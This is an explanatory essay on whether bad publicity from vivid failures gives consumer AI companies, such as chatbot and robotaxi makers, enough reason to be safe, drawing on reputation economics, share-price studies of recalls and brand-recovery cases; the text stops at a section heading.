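# Do highly publicised failures give consumer AI companies enough reason to be safe?

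## What is the argument that bad publicity keeps AI companies safe?

Consumer AI companies sell four main kinds of product to the public: chatbots, which answer questions and carry out tasks; companion apps, which are chatbots that play the part of a friend or partner; robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver; and driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake a private car while its driver keeps watch. Users have almost no way to check how safe these products are. A passenger cannot inspect a robotaxi's software, and a parent cannot tell from a few friendly exchanges what a companion app will write to a distressed teenager.

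Governments therefore have to judge how much safety these companies would provide without new rules. One view is that they would provide quite a lot, because a company that sells to the public depends on trust, which a single shocking failure can destroy. The damage comes from a vivid single-incident failure, meaning one event with a clear victim or image that the press reports widely and people can easily trace to one company's product. On this view, a company that fears such an event will take care whether or not the law requires it.

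The reasoning is older than AI. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workmen because customers had to trust them with precious metal. Economists developed this idea into a theory two centuries later.

### Why a trusted name is worth protecting

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what would keep a seller honest if nobody could enforce a contract. In their model, buyers cannot judge quality before they pay, but they find out afterwards and tell all the other buyers. A company that cheats one customer therefore loses all its customers in the next period.

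The threat of losing future sales gives a company a reason to be honest only if the price stays far enough above cost to make those sales profitable. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making a good product, an honest company earns nothing extra on future sales, so it gives up nothing by losing them. It does better to make a cheap version, sell it once at the full price and leave. Klein and Leffler compare the premium above cost to "protection money" that customers pay for good behaviour. Because profits attract rivals, companies end up spending the premium on things such as advertising or an expensive sign, which work like collateral on a loan because they lose their value if the company loses its good reputation.

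How large does the premium have to be? Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, compared two plans open to a seller with a good name. The seller can cut corners, earn p − c₀ once and quit, where p is the price and c₀ is the cost of the worst product that anyone may sell. Or the seller can go on making the good product at cost c and earn p − c in every period for ever. At an interest rate of r per period, that stream is worth (p − c)(1 + r)/r today. The honest plan is at least as good when

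p ≥ c + r(c − c₀)

and in Shapiro's model the entry of new sellers holds the price at exactly that level. Suppose a careful service costs $15 per customer per year, a careless one costs $5, and the interest rate is 5%. Customers then need to pay only 50 cents above cost to keep the seller honest, which looks like a bargain.

The bargain depends on customers noticing a drop in quality within a year. If they take ten years to notice, the same model gives a premium of about $6.30. If they have a one in ten chance of noticing in any year, it gives $5. Shapiro gives safety features as an example of something buyers struggle to detect even after purchase. The journal version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983), keeps the central result that good products must sell above cost to stop sellers from cutting quality and profiting from their reputations. Shapiro had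 already concluded in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (1982) that reputation can work only imperfectly because it rewards quality after a lag.

Thousands of people can ride in a carelessly engineered robotaxi, arrive safely and learn nothing about the engineering, because ordinary experience reveals a small risk very slowly. Customers all learn of the risk at once from a widely reported crash, including those who never had a problem. So the strongest form of the argument assumes that accidents are visible and that the press reports them, but it doesn't assume that customers are experts.

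Klein and Leffler also note that a company that expects its sales to grow needs a smaller premium to stay honest, because it has more future income at stake. This favours the argument, since it describes a successful AI company fairly well. But in the same model, a company that everyone knows to be in its last period of business will cheat whatever price it charges, and a failing start-up that is about to run out of money is close to that position.

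Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, make the best general case that bad publicity pushes companies to be safe in real markets. They argue that lawsuits by injured customers add little safety for many widely sold products, because lost sales and regulation already give companies much of the incentive they need. Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% after seven people died from contaminated capsules in 1982. Odwalla's juice sales fell by 90% in 1996 after products containing *E. coli* killed one person and made sixty others ill. Polinsky and Shavell expect the effect to be strongest for mass-market products, because journalists and regulators watch them closely and the large companies that sell them usually have other products and future sales to protect. The biggest chatbots and car brands fit that description.

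People who make this argument also say that customers react less if the harm is small or rare, if it is hard to trace to the product, if it appears years later, or if the company conceals it.

Two recent papers include the press in their models of AI development. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development* (2025) simulates populations of self-interested AI developers and users, in which successful strategies spread. Media coverage can push the developers towards safe products, but not when the coverage is too unreliable, or when either safety or access to the media costs too much. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) treats commentators as players with interests of their own. Unsafe development rose in runs where factual reporting collapsed, and developers had less room to skip precautions when commentators had enough reason to report accurately. Neither simulation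 measures how strong the effect is in real markets, but both show that the argument depends on someone being willing to pay for good reporting.

### The evidence from self-driving cars

The best-known version of the argument about AI is in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They hold that AI will spread through the economy slowly, as electricity did, and that familiar tools can manage most of its risks. They expect that "in many cases" market forces will give companies enough incentive to prevent accidents, and they want safety regulation to fill any gaps.

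Their main example is the self-driving industry, where they compare four companies. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google, reportedly has a strong safety culture, deploys its cars conservatively and publishes more than it has to. It also has the best safety outcomes. Cruise, owned by General Motors, expanded more aggressively and had worse ones. Uber's self-driving unit was notorious for lax safety. Tesla's critics have often accused it of using its customers as test drivers. Commercial success correlated with safety. Waymo leads, Cruise was about to close when they wrote, and Uber had to sell its unit. Tesla was facing lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, and they left open how much its attitude would hurt it. They "think that these correlations are causal."

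The sample is only four companies, one of which had not yet produced a result. A company with better technology might also have both fewer crashes and more customers, without the first causing the second. Narayanan and Kapoor can point to a mechanism beyond the correlation, since Cruise fell behind in large part because it lost its licence. But that mechanism depends on a regulator. They credit regulation with a "small but helpful role", yet they also say that the constant threat of losing a licence kept companies in check, which suggests the role may not have been small.

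Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this argument has limits. They write that races to cut safety have been extremely common in the history of industry, and they list garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mines and early aviation. In each case companies could leave other people to bear the consequences of poor safety, and the race ended once regulation made the companies bear them. Social media is their modern counterexample. A car crash is fairly easy to attribute to a product and immediately hurts the maker's reputation, whereas researchers still dispute which harms social media feeds cause. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. It is unclear which of the two a companion app, for example, would resemble.

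They also warn that a failure at a very large company could do catastrophic damage before the company went bankrupt. And they don't apply the market argument to people who deliberately use AI to do harm. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) proposes defending against cyberattacks and biological weapons through resilience, for example better security for hospitals and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The commercial interests of AI companies play almost no part in that defence.

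### When is an incentive large enough?

This debate depends heavily on the word "adequate", which has a fairly exact meaning in economics. Polinsky and Shavell use the example of a chainsaw guard that costs $25 and prevents $100 of expected injuries. If buyers understand the risk, they will pay $25 more for a saw with the guard, so the manufacturer will fit it. The manufacturer's interest then coincides with society's, because the people who would be injured choose the saw themselves and know its risks.

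Drop either condition and the two interests can separate. Let c be the cost of a precaution and Δp the amount by which it lowers the probability of an accident. Let H be the total harm the accident would do to everyone, and L the loss the company itself would suffer. Then:

- the company takes the precaution if Δp × L > c;
- society wants the precaution if Δp × H > c.

An incentive is adequate when the company's expected loss from causing harm is large enough to make it take every precaution whose benefit to society exceeds its cost. That loss depends on the chance that someone traces the harm to the company. If exposure would cost $500 million but has a one in ten chance of happening, the expected loss is $50 million.

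Suppose a precaution, such as an extra round of testing, costs $2 million and cuts the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points. The accident would do $20 million of harm, but the company would lose $500 million because of the bad publicity. The precaution saves the company an expected $10 million, so the company takes it. Society gains an expected $0.4 million, which is less than the precaution costs, so by this measure the company is too careful.

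If the figures were swapped, the accident would do $500 million of harm but cost the company only $20 million, perhaps because the victims are scattered and the cause is unclear. The precaution would then be worth $10 million to society but only $0.4 million to the company, so the company would leave it out.

The company will take this precaution if its own loss from a failure would exceed $100 million (c divided by Δp), whereas society wants it to do so if the total harm would exceed that amount. We can therefore learn little from the size of a reputational loss until we know which failures cause it. The incentive may be adequate if the most harmful failures get the most publicity. But if coverage depends on what makes a good story, a company could spend heavily to prevent embarrassing chatbot answers and neglect a duller fault that hurts more people.

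Society's account leaves out the company's $500 million loss because much of it is not a loss to society. Customers who abandon one robotaxi service mostly give their money to someone else. Cooter and Porat (2001), in *Should Courts Deduct Nonlegal Sanctions from Damages*, likewise observe that social penalties usually hurt the wrongdoer and benefit other people. They argue that courts should, in principle, subtract that benefit from the damages they award, or the two penalties together will deter too much. Audi's experience shows that excessive punishment can happen. Its US sales fell by 69% in the 1980s after reports that its cars accelerated on their own, and a US study later blamed the drivers.

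An extra month of testing also costs a company more than the testers' wages if a rival launches in the meantime. If the delay loses the company $50 million of business, the precaution costs it $52 million, and even the fear of a $500 million scandal, worth $10 million in the example, doesn't justify it. Most of that $50 million is again a transfer between companies, so the cost to society is still close to $2 million. The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge thinks commercial pressure is outweighing caution. In The Guardian's *Warning AI race to market raises risk of Hindenburg-style disaster* (2026), he calls the commercial pressure behind AI "unbearable" and a disaster like that of the airship Hindenburg "very plausible". He cites chatbots whose safeguards users can easily get around as a sign of companies' priorities. This is an expert's judgement and doesn't rest on an estimate of L,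 but it directly challenges the claim that fear of scandal already makes companies careful.

### Four ways a failure can cost a company

L is a sum of several losses, and they behave differently. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) names market forces, liability and regulation as the outside mechanisms that shape an AI company's incentives. It helps to divide market forces in two, which gives four channels:

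- **Customers** can cancel, switch to a rival or refuse to pay as much.
- **Investors** can sell their shares or demand better terms for new money, a serious matter for a company that depends on outside capital.
- **Courts** can order the company to compensate people it has harmed.
- **Regulators** can fine the company, force a recall or impose a permit suspension, an order that withdraws or narrows its permission to operate.

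The first two channels and the loss of business partners make up the reputational penalty, which is the value a company loses because people trust it less. It excludes fines, damages and repair costs. The claim that bad publicity is enough on its own is about this part of L.

In practice the channels can strengthen one another. Polinsky and Shavell accept that a lawsuit can alert customers and regulators to a hidden defect. Reputation keeps a company honest only if customers are actually ready to punish it, which is costly. *Product Liability versus Reputation* (Ganuza, Gomez and Robles, 2016) shows that liability law reduces this cost. A legal minimum standard also helps in Shapiro's model. It raises c₀, so a seller saves less by lowering quality and a smaller premium keeps the seller honest. But one channel can also weaken another. In one version of the simulation in *Media and responsible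 AI governance*, commentators investigate developers so well that regulators stop putting proper effort into their own checks, which works as long as the commentators keep investigating.

Some victims can't punish a company by taking their business elsewhere, because they were never its customers. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of fishermen whose waters an oil company pollutes. The case for legal liability is stronger for such victims. A pedestrian hit by a robotaxi is in the same position. Passengers may still stop using the service, out of sympathy or fear for themselves, but the pedestrian has to rely on their reaction or turn to the courts and regulators.

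Narayanan and Kapoor offer self-driving cars as a case in which the market rewarded safety, and in the end it did. But the harm to Cruise that they single out was the loss of its licence, which came through the fourth channel, regulators. Chatbots and companion apps generally operate without a licence of that kind, so a scandal over one of them would have to hurt the company more through customers, investors and courts.

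## How much do companies lose when their products fail?

Investors leave the clearest record of any group that can punish a company. Court cases take years, and a chatbot company can keep its cancellation figures private, but anyone can look up a listed company's value the day before a failure and the day after. Economists have used share prices since the 1980s to estimate the cost of product recalls, in which a company asks customers to return a faulty product or have it repaired. The evidence on AI failures is newer, and there is much less of it.

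### Measuring a loss from a share price

The usual method is the event study, which estimates the cost of a piece of news from how far a share price moves beyond what the market explains. Suppose a company worth $40 billion announces a recall and its shares fall 3.1% that day. The whole market also fell, by 0.5%, so some of the loss probably has nothing to do with the recall. To find out how much, a researcher looks at how the share moved over the previous few months. If it tended to move 1.2% for every 1% move in the market, the market accounts for a fall of 0.6%. The rest is the abnormal return:

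−3.1% − (1.2 × −0.5%) = −2.5%

For a company worth $40 billion, that is a loss of $1 billion. If repairs, fines and damages will cost $300 million, the other $700 million is the reputational penalty.

One company's share price movement on one day is weak evidence, because shares often move by a percentage point or two for no identifiable reason. Researchers therefore average over many events. If abnormal returns on an ordinary day have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the average of 100 unrelated events has a standard error of 0.2 points. An average fall of 0.6% would then be three standard errors from zero, which would be unlikely to arise by chance.

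Estimates based on share prices can still be wrong. A share price responds only to the part of the news that surprises investors, so if they already thought a recall 40% likely, the announcement will move the price by only 60% of what the recall costs. Other news about the company can also move the price on the same day. *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior* (Bromiley and Marcus, 1989) examined 91 car recalls and found that in 64% of cases the Wall Street Journal ran another story about the same company on the day it reported the recall.

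The estimate of the reputational penalty is also only as accurate as the estimate of the other costs. If the company in the example ends up paying $900 million instead of $300 million, and investors expected that, then most of what looked like lost trust was an expected legal bill. The method also covers only failures that became public, so it misses defects that companies kept hidden.

### What recalls did to carmakers' shares

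Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, found that shareholders lost far more than the direct cost of recalls in both the car and prescription drug industries. The car sample included 116 recalls by General Motors, Ford and Chrysler between 1967 and 1981. Later papers cite different figures from the study for the carmakers' shareholders. Marcus and Bromiley (1988), in *The Rationale for Regulation*, report losses of nearly seven times the direct cost, while Jovanovic (2020), in *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, reports twelve times. Either multiple would mean that most of the loss was beyond the direct cost of the recall, and the argument that bad publicity gives companies enough reason to be safe depends on such losses.

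Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They reclassified some recalls and dropped those that came too close to another recall, because the effect of one could distort the estimate for the other, according to *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices* (Stephan, 2018), an undergraduate thesis that reviews both papers. This cut the sample from 63 recalls in 1975–81 to 29. The average loss over eleven days fell from 2.48% to 0.31%, too small to distinguish from zero, and only one of the 29 recalls had a significant effect by itself.

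Marcus and Bromiley tried to replicate the original result with 119 large recalls from four two-year periods between 1967 and 1983. They found a similar fall around the announcement, but the shares recovered most of the loss about a week later. In their 1989 paper, they removed every recall that the Wall Street Journal had hinted at during the previous year, and the rebound remained. Shares fell 0.64% over two days, then gained 1.11% on the sixth and seventh days after the announcement. None of Jarrell and Peltzman's windows had included the sixth day.

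| Study | Car recalls | Period | Days measured | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jarrell and Peltzman | 116 | 1967–81 | 3 | −0.81% |
| Jarrell and Peltzman, later years | 63 | 1975–81 | 11 | −2.48% |
| Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly | 29 | 1975–81 | 11 | −0.31% (not significant) |
| Marcus and Bromiley | 119 | 1967–83, four periods | 2 | −0.72% |
| Bromiley and Marcus | 91 | 1967–83, four periods | 2 | −0.64% |
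| Stephan | 201 | 1980–2016 | 11 | about zero (not significant) |

The rebound may have occurred because investors overreacted to bad news and then corrected themselves, but Bromiley and Marcus accept that it could be an anomaly in their data.

Stephan's result also needs some care because he picked recalls by size, those covering more than 250,000 vehicles, so a faulty bonnet latch counts as much as a dangerous airbag. He explains the lack of an effect by arguing that investors have seen so many recalls that they now price them in. That may be true of cars, but it doesn't seem to hold for products in general. *Product Recalls and Security Prices* covers 1,460 recalls that US agencies announced between 1990 and 2014 and reports significant losses around the announcement, with an effect that varied by industry.

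A company probably loses less than 1% of its value in an ordinary car recall, and the loss may not last two weeks. But most recalls are routine, while the argument about AI companies is about single, vivid incidents. An average over hundreds of recalls could hide a few very expensive ones.

### Would losses of this size deter anyone?

Bromiley and Marcus tested this on one of the least routine cases available, the Ford Pinto, a small car with a dangerous fuel tank. A government investigation in 1978 linked the defect to 27 deaths. Fixing the tank before sale would have cost between $11 and $23 per car in 1981 prices. Bromiley and Marcus estimate that leaving the defect in 1.5 million cars was worth between $5.3 million and $21 million to Ford, after paying for lawsuits and counting the sales it gained by launching early.

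A recall could wipe out that gain. Ford was worth about $4.2 billion, so the average two-day fall of 0.64% would cost its shareholders about $27 million. But Ford would have to weigh that loss by the chance of a recall actually happening:

- with a gain of $5.3 million, the defect pays unless the chance of a recall is above about 20%;
- with a gain of $21 million, it pays unless the chance is above about 79%.

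The real chance was probably lower than either figure, because even defects the regulator knew about often didn't lead to a recall. Between 1981 and 1987 the US road safety regulator requested 29 recalls of American cars, vans and light trucks, and only seven of those requests led to any recall.

The $27 million is also less than the lowest estimate of the recall's direct cost to Ford, which was $33.8 million. Bromiley and Marcus's high estimate includes $98 million for lost sales and for the bonuses that Ford paid dealers to keep selling the car. By these numbers, Ford suffered no reputational penalty. That is hard to believe for the Pinto, one of the most notorious cars ever made, and the likely reason for the result is that Bromiley and Marcus applied the average reaction to a recall. Their calculation is a better test of whether investors deter ordinary defects, and by that test they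 mostly do not.

Two of their other findings matter more for AI. When they split the recalls by period, the average fall was statistically significant only in 1977–78, when the regulator was enforcing the rules vigorously. Using the larger fall from those years lowers the two thresholds from 20% to 9% and from 79% to 34%. So investors seem to have punished carmakers most when they expected the government to punish them too, which makes it difficult to treat the market as a substitute for regulation.

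In about 40% of the recalls, the company's shares did better than usual around the announcement. Working out the average effect takes dozens of cases, and the typical manager sees only a handful. A manager who remembered two or three recalls where the shares did better might reasonably conclude that investors don't mind.

### Why reputation can be valuable and still too weak

Jovanovic takes the losses as given and asks what they imply about safety. In his model, a company chooses how much effort, x, to put into quality, at a cost of x²/2. Buyers can't observe this effort, so they pay for the effort they expect. Defects occur at a rate of λ − x, where λ is the rate with no effort. After a defect, the company pays compensation c, and its value falls from v to k, the value of a newcomer with no track record. The difference, v − k, is the value of its reputation.

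More effort therefore helps the company only by making a defect less likely, and it chooses

x = (v − k) + c

In other words, effort equals what the company would lose in a recall. If buyers could see effort and pay for it, the company would choose

x = p + c

where p is what buyers will pay for an extra unit of quality. Effort improves everything the company sells, including all the products that never fail, but it earns nothing for that improvement because nobody can see it.

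Jovanovic fitted the model to 48,000 records of US vehicle recalls from 1978 to 2007. He also required the average loss from a recall to be six times its direct cost, a compromise between several share-price studies. In the fitted model, reputation is 8.3% of firm value and welfare is 26% of the best attainable level. The journal version (2021) reports the same figures.

These figures are compatible because the direct cost is so small. In the model it is around half a percent of sales, so even six times that amount is small. The average company in the model makes only about 15% of the ideal effort, and recalls happen at a rate of 0.149 a year instead of the ideal 0.016. Buyers pay nearly four times as much for each unit of quality as they would if effort were visible, which accounts for the 26%. Shareholders care about an asset worth 8.3% of their company, but it gives them a reason to prevent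 only a fraction of the defects worth preventing. Jovanovic therefore proposes adding a tax on recalls.

The 26% figure is much less certain than the reasoning behind it, because it depends on how demand responds to price and how quickly effort becomes more expensive. Jovanovic shows that with a different cost curve, welfare could come close to 100%. The share-price studies he relies on are also disputed. But if Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly are right that investors barely react, the shortfall in safety should be larger, because in the model a company with no reputation to lose makes the least effort.

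The equation for effort also implies that the best companies should suffer most from a failure. A company with a long clean record has a high v and a lot to lose, while one that has just had a recall has already fallen to k and can't fall any further. Rhee and Haunschild (2006), in *The Liability of Good Reputation*, found this pattern in US car recalls from 1975 to 1999. Highly regarded carmakers suffered a larger penalty, which Jovanovic describes as a loss of later sales. Rhee and Haunschild attribute this to buyers expecting higher quality from these carmakers, so that a defect violates their expectations more. Carmakers lost less if they had few equally respected rivals or were known for a particular kind of car.

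A robotaxi company with an excellent record therefore has a strong reason to protect it, but the maker of a companion app that people already distrust has much less reason to improve. The companion app may also be more likely to hurt somebody.

The model also predicts that companies become careless straight after a recall, since a second one would cost them little more. The evidence for this is weaker. Jovanovic infers it from recalls becoming less frequent as a product gets older, but he admits that manufacturers may simply find the obvious defects first. By contrast, *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, which covers 27 carmakers between 1995 and 2011, found that larger recalls led to fewer injuries and fewer recalls later on, partly because the cars became more reliable. Companies do seem to learn from a large recall, though perhaps because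 their engineers examine the faulty cars and find out what went wrong, rather than because their share price falls.

### The penalty for acting early

Investors' reactions can also make a company less safe. In *Does a Firm's Product-Recall Strategy Affect Its Financial Value?*, Chen, Ganesan and Liu (2009) examined publicised cases of defective or dangerous products, using recalls under the US Consumer Product Safety Commission from 1996 to 2007. Share prices fell further when companies responded proactively than when they were more passive, whatever the type of company or product.

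Their explanation is that when a company recalls a product before anyone forces it to, investors infer that the problem must be serious and the eventual bill large. This inference is reasonable, and investors needn't dislike safety to make it, but it gives managers a bad incentive to delay recalls. Suppose an early recall would certainly cost a company $1 billion in market value, while waiting carries a 20% chance of a scandal that costs $3 billion. Waiting then has an expected cost of $600 million, so a manager who looks only at the share price will wait, and customers will keep using the product.

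General Motors knew about a faulty ignition switch for more than a decade before it recalled the cars. The government later fined the company $900 million for the delay.

The same problem could be worse for AI. Companies that run chatbots and robotaxis learn a great deal from near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, and often nobody outside the company knows about them. If investors react to voluntary disclosures as they did in Chen and colleagues' study, a company that publishes its near misses will look more dangerous than a rival that doesn't.

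### What investors have punished in AI

Song, Deng and Wang (2025) applied the event-study method to 120 failures of AI services and found that failures of accuracy cost companies more than failures of safety, privacy or fairness. This is a problem for the claim that fear of scandal keeps AI companies safe, because it suggests that investors worry most about whether the product works. An inaccurate product may lose customers for years, whereas the victims of a privacy or fairness failure may never find out, or may not be customers at all.

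Investors may still react to some safety failures. The ones so far may have been fairly mild, and a sample of 120 split four ways leaves few cases in some groups. An event study of AI failures at five financial firms has an even smaller sample. With the 2-point daily variation assumed earlier, an average over five firms has a standard error of about 0.9 points. A true fall of 1% would be very hard to distinguish from no fall, and unrelated news about one of the five firms could determine the result.

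Alphabet suffered the most famous loss of this kind after its subsidiary Google published an advertisement in February 2023 for Bard, a chatbot it had not yet released to the public. In the advertisement, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value on the day Reuters pointed out the mistake, according to *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* (Reuters, 2023).

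The shares closed nearly 8% lower, while the broad US market fell by about 1%. Even if the shares typically move 1.2 times as much as the market, their abnormal return was around −6%, many times the average for a car recall.

An event study can't show how much of the fall was due to the mistake, because other things may also have lowered the share price. Microsoft had presented a new version of its search engine, built on OpenAI's technology, the day before. Google held its own AI event in Paris on the day of the fall, and it disappointed many viewers. Investors were already wondering whether chatbots would take away Google's search business, and a wrong answer in an advertisement looked like evidence that Google was behind. By May the shares were above their old price, though the market had risen too.

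Bard's mistake hurt nobody. In the terms of the earlier example, H was close to zero and L may have been tens of billions of dollars. The case shows that a single embarrassing failure can be extremely expensive even for a very large company, but it doesn't show that the expensive failures are the harmful ones. The easiest lessons for Alphabet's managers to draw were to check their advertisements and perhaps to release a competitive chatbot sooner.

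### When shareholders have little power

A falling share price disciplines a company's leaders only through its consequences. Shareholders can vote out the directors, or a buyer can take over the company and replace its managers. Managers who own shares lose money, and the company has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount of new money. Each of these pressures is weaker in some of the companies that matter most for AI.

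Many AI start-ups have no listed shares, so they have no daily share price that could fall after a failure. Investors set a new value when the company next raises money, perhaps a year later, and by then one bad week may matter much less than a year of growth. Other AI businesses are part of much larger companies, as Cruise was of General Motors and Waymo is of Alphabet. If a robotaxi unit makes up 3% of its parent's value and a crash wipes out a third of the unit's value, the parent's shares should fall by 1%, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary day's movement.

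Founders can also keep control after a company lists. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held a majority of the votes at Alphabet, so other shareholders could not have removed them over Bard. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, goes further in its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. Fortune described the arrangement in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). A body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. A single share, which the seven co-founders hold through a company of their own, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Their control ends only if fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days.

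Public shareholders would therefore have almost no way to replace the people in charge after a scandal, and a hostile takeover would be close to impossible. The founders' wealth gives them some reason to care about the share price. But each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing voting control.

The need for money is harder to escape. Training and running large AI models takes a great deal of outside capital, and a company whose share price has halved must sell twice as many shares to raise the same sum. Employees paid partly in shares may also leave. These pressures apply no matter who controls the votes. They may be investors' strongest influence over a company that spends more than it earns, though they are weaker when investors are competing to put money in.

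A company can sometimes be safer when its shareholders have little power. If investors punish early recalls and care more about accuracy than about harm, a founder who can ignore them can withdraw a dangerous product at once and accept the fall in the share price. A trust with no stake in the share price might even insist on the withdrawal. But the founder could also ignore investors and keep the product on sale.

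## How long does damage to a brand last, and do rivals gain?

When a share price falls after a scandal, investors are guessing how much profit the company will lose. Sales figures show how many customers left and when they came back. Marketing researchers have studied these figures for product-harm crises, which are publicised cases of defective or dangerous products. Much of the best evidence concerns groceries, because scanner data record what people buy and shoppers can change brands on their next trip.

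### A peanut butter recall

In June 1996, Australian health authorities linked Kraft's peanut butter to a salmonella outbreak with more than 100 reported cases. Contaminated nuts from a supplier had gone into one of the company's brands, Eta. The company withdrew Eta and, as a precaution, its leading brand, also called Kraft. Neither was on sale for 21 weeks. Van Heerde, Helsen and Dekimpe (2007), in *The Impact of a Product-Harm Crisis on Marketing Effectiveness*, followed weekly sales at a large supermarket chain from more than a year before the recall until three years after it.

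In the first four weeks back on the shelves, Eta sold 59% less than it had just before the recall, and Kraft sold 29% less. To measure the whole loss, Van Heerde and colleagues used the earlier data to forecast what each brand would have earned without a crisis:

| Period | Eta's revenue against forecast | Kraft's revenue against forecast |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 1996 | −90% | −84% |
| January–June 1997 | −7% | −6% |
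| July–December 1997 | +2% | −2% |

Nearly all of the loss came in the half-year when the products were off the shelves for 21 weeks. Within about a year of their return, both brands were earning roughly what the forecast implied.

Simple averages look worse for Eta. Over the three years after the recall, it sold 19% less per week, by weight, than before, while Kraft sold 10% more. The recall also made Eta's advertising less effective. Before the crisis, 1% more advertising eventually raised its sales by about 0.32%. Afterwards the figure was 0.06%, too small to distinguish from zero. Van Heerde and colleagues calculate that returning Eta to its old sales from that first-month low would have required about AU$374,000 of advertising a week, permanently, compared with the AU$3,400 or so it had been spending.

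Kraft's customers also became more sensitive to price, so the brand could no longer charge more without losing sales. In the theory of reputation, a trusted name is valuable because it lets a company charge a premium. Even if a brand wins back all its customers, it may earn less from each of them.

This is a single case with no control group, and at least two other well-known papers study the same recall.

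### Does more publicity mean a bigger loss?

In *Rising From the Ashes*, Cleeren, van Heerde and Dekimpe (2012) examined 60 grocery recalls in Britain and the Netherlands between 2000 and 2007. They used household purchase records to compare the year before each recall with the year after, and counted how many of the main national newspapers had reported it. All 17 British newspapers in their set covered salmonella in Cadbury's chocolate, but only one covered a recall of sweets containing plastic.

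Cleeren and colleagues found no significant relationship between how much coverage a brand received and the change in its share of household purchases, although the brands with the most coverage should have lost the most if bad publicity is what punishes a company. Coverage seemed to make a brand's later advertising more effective, perhaps because people remembered the name after forgetting why it was in the news. Admitting blame also had no significant direct effect on a brand's share, but it made advertising less effective and customers more sensitive to price.

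This counts against the argument that publicity pushes companies to be safe, but the sample is a weak test of it. Less than a quarter of the newspapers covered the average recall, and some recalls involved nothing worse than a wrong label. Comparing whole years can also hide a sharp fall in the first few weeks.

Evidence from car recalls suggests the opposite. *Marketing research on product-harm crises* (Cleeren, Dekimpe and van Heerde, 2017) reviews 25 articles, including Liu and Shankar's study of 359 US car recalls. Buyers reacted more strongly when a recall got more media attention, had more severe consequences, or involved a brand they considered high quality. The most likely explanation is that coverage matters when the harm is serious, and that people soon forget less serious cases, such as plastic in sweets.

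### Who gets forgiven?

Dawar and Pillutla (2000), in *Impact of Product-Harm Crises on Brand Equity*, tested whether a good name protects a company. They told business students that laptops had exploded and injured people's hands and faces. Some students read that the maker was Compaq, which an earlier group had rated as caring about its customers, and others read that it was Zeos, which that group had rated much lower. The maker either apologised and offered a recall and compensation, gave an ambiguous response, or stonewalled. The students then rated the brand on trust, quality, desirability and how likely they were to buy it. Dawar and Pillutla combined the answers into one score, with zero close to the average:

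| What students read | Compaq | Zeos |
|---|---|---|
| No crisis | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| Apology, recall and compensation | 0.69 | −0.80 |
| Ambiguous response | 0.64 | −0.94 |
| Stonewalling | 0.43 | −1.20 |

Zeos lost more when it did everything right than Compaq did when it stonewalled, and Compaq's loss was not statistically significant with either response. People seem to interpret a company's response based on what they already believe about the company.

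This is hard to reconcile with the car recalls in the previous section, where highly regarded makers suffered the larger penalty. An experiment by Germann and colleagues, described in the 2017 review, may explain the difference. People committed to a brand reacted less than others to a minor recall but more than others to a severe one. Users of a popular AI company might likewise excuse small failures but feel betrayed by a grave one. That would support the argument about vivid incidents, at least for companies that people like.

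### Tylenol and Chipotle

In 1982, seven people died after taking capsules of the painkiller Tylenol that somebody had filled with cyanide. The manufacturer, Johnson & Johnson, recalled about 31 million bottles at a cost of around $100 million, and within weeks began introducing a package with three seals. Tylenol's market share fell from about 35% to less than 10%, but was back to about 30% a year later.

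The American restaurant chain Chipotle recovered much more slowly from a series of *E. coli*, salmonella and norovirus outbreaks in 2015. Hundreds of people fell ill, but nobody died. Sales at established restaurants were down about 30% from a year earlier in the first quarter of 2016, and about 22% in the third. Annual profit fell from $476 million in 2015 to $23 million in 2016, and had recovered only to $350 million by 2019.

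Johnson & Johnson recovered faster than Chipotle, even though its poisoned capsules killed seven people and Chipotle's food killed nobody. The most obvious reason is that Chipotle seemed more to blame. A criminal had poisoned the capsules, so Johnson & Johnson looked like another victim, whereas Chipotle ran its own kitchens and had advertised its food as better than ordinary fast food.

Tylenol's remedy was also easier for customers to check, because they could see whether the seals on a bottle were intact. Chipotle changed how it prepared food and closed its restaurants for a few hours to talk to staff about safety, but customers could not see whether the lettuce was clean. Investigators never identified the ingredient behind the *E. coli* outbreaks, and in 2017 norovirus made customers ill at a Chipotle in Virginia.

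Tylenol's users also had fewer alternatives than a burrito chain's customers, who could eat next door if they were nervous. Americans could not buy ibuprofen without a prescription until 1984, and aspirin upsets some people's stomachs.

Habit probably helped Tylenol, though the research on habit is mixed. One study of the Australian peanut butter recall found that loyalty to a brand before the crisis reduced the damage. But in the 60 grocery recalls, the most loyal households cut their purchases of the brand more than other households did. Part of that result may be arithmetic, since a household that buys only one brand can't raise that brand's share of its purchases, only lower it.

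Two cases are too few to separate the effects of these influences. But none of them depends on how much harm the product did, and Johnson & Johnson was responsible for only one, the remedy.

### What a short collapse costs

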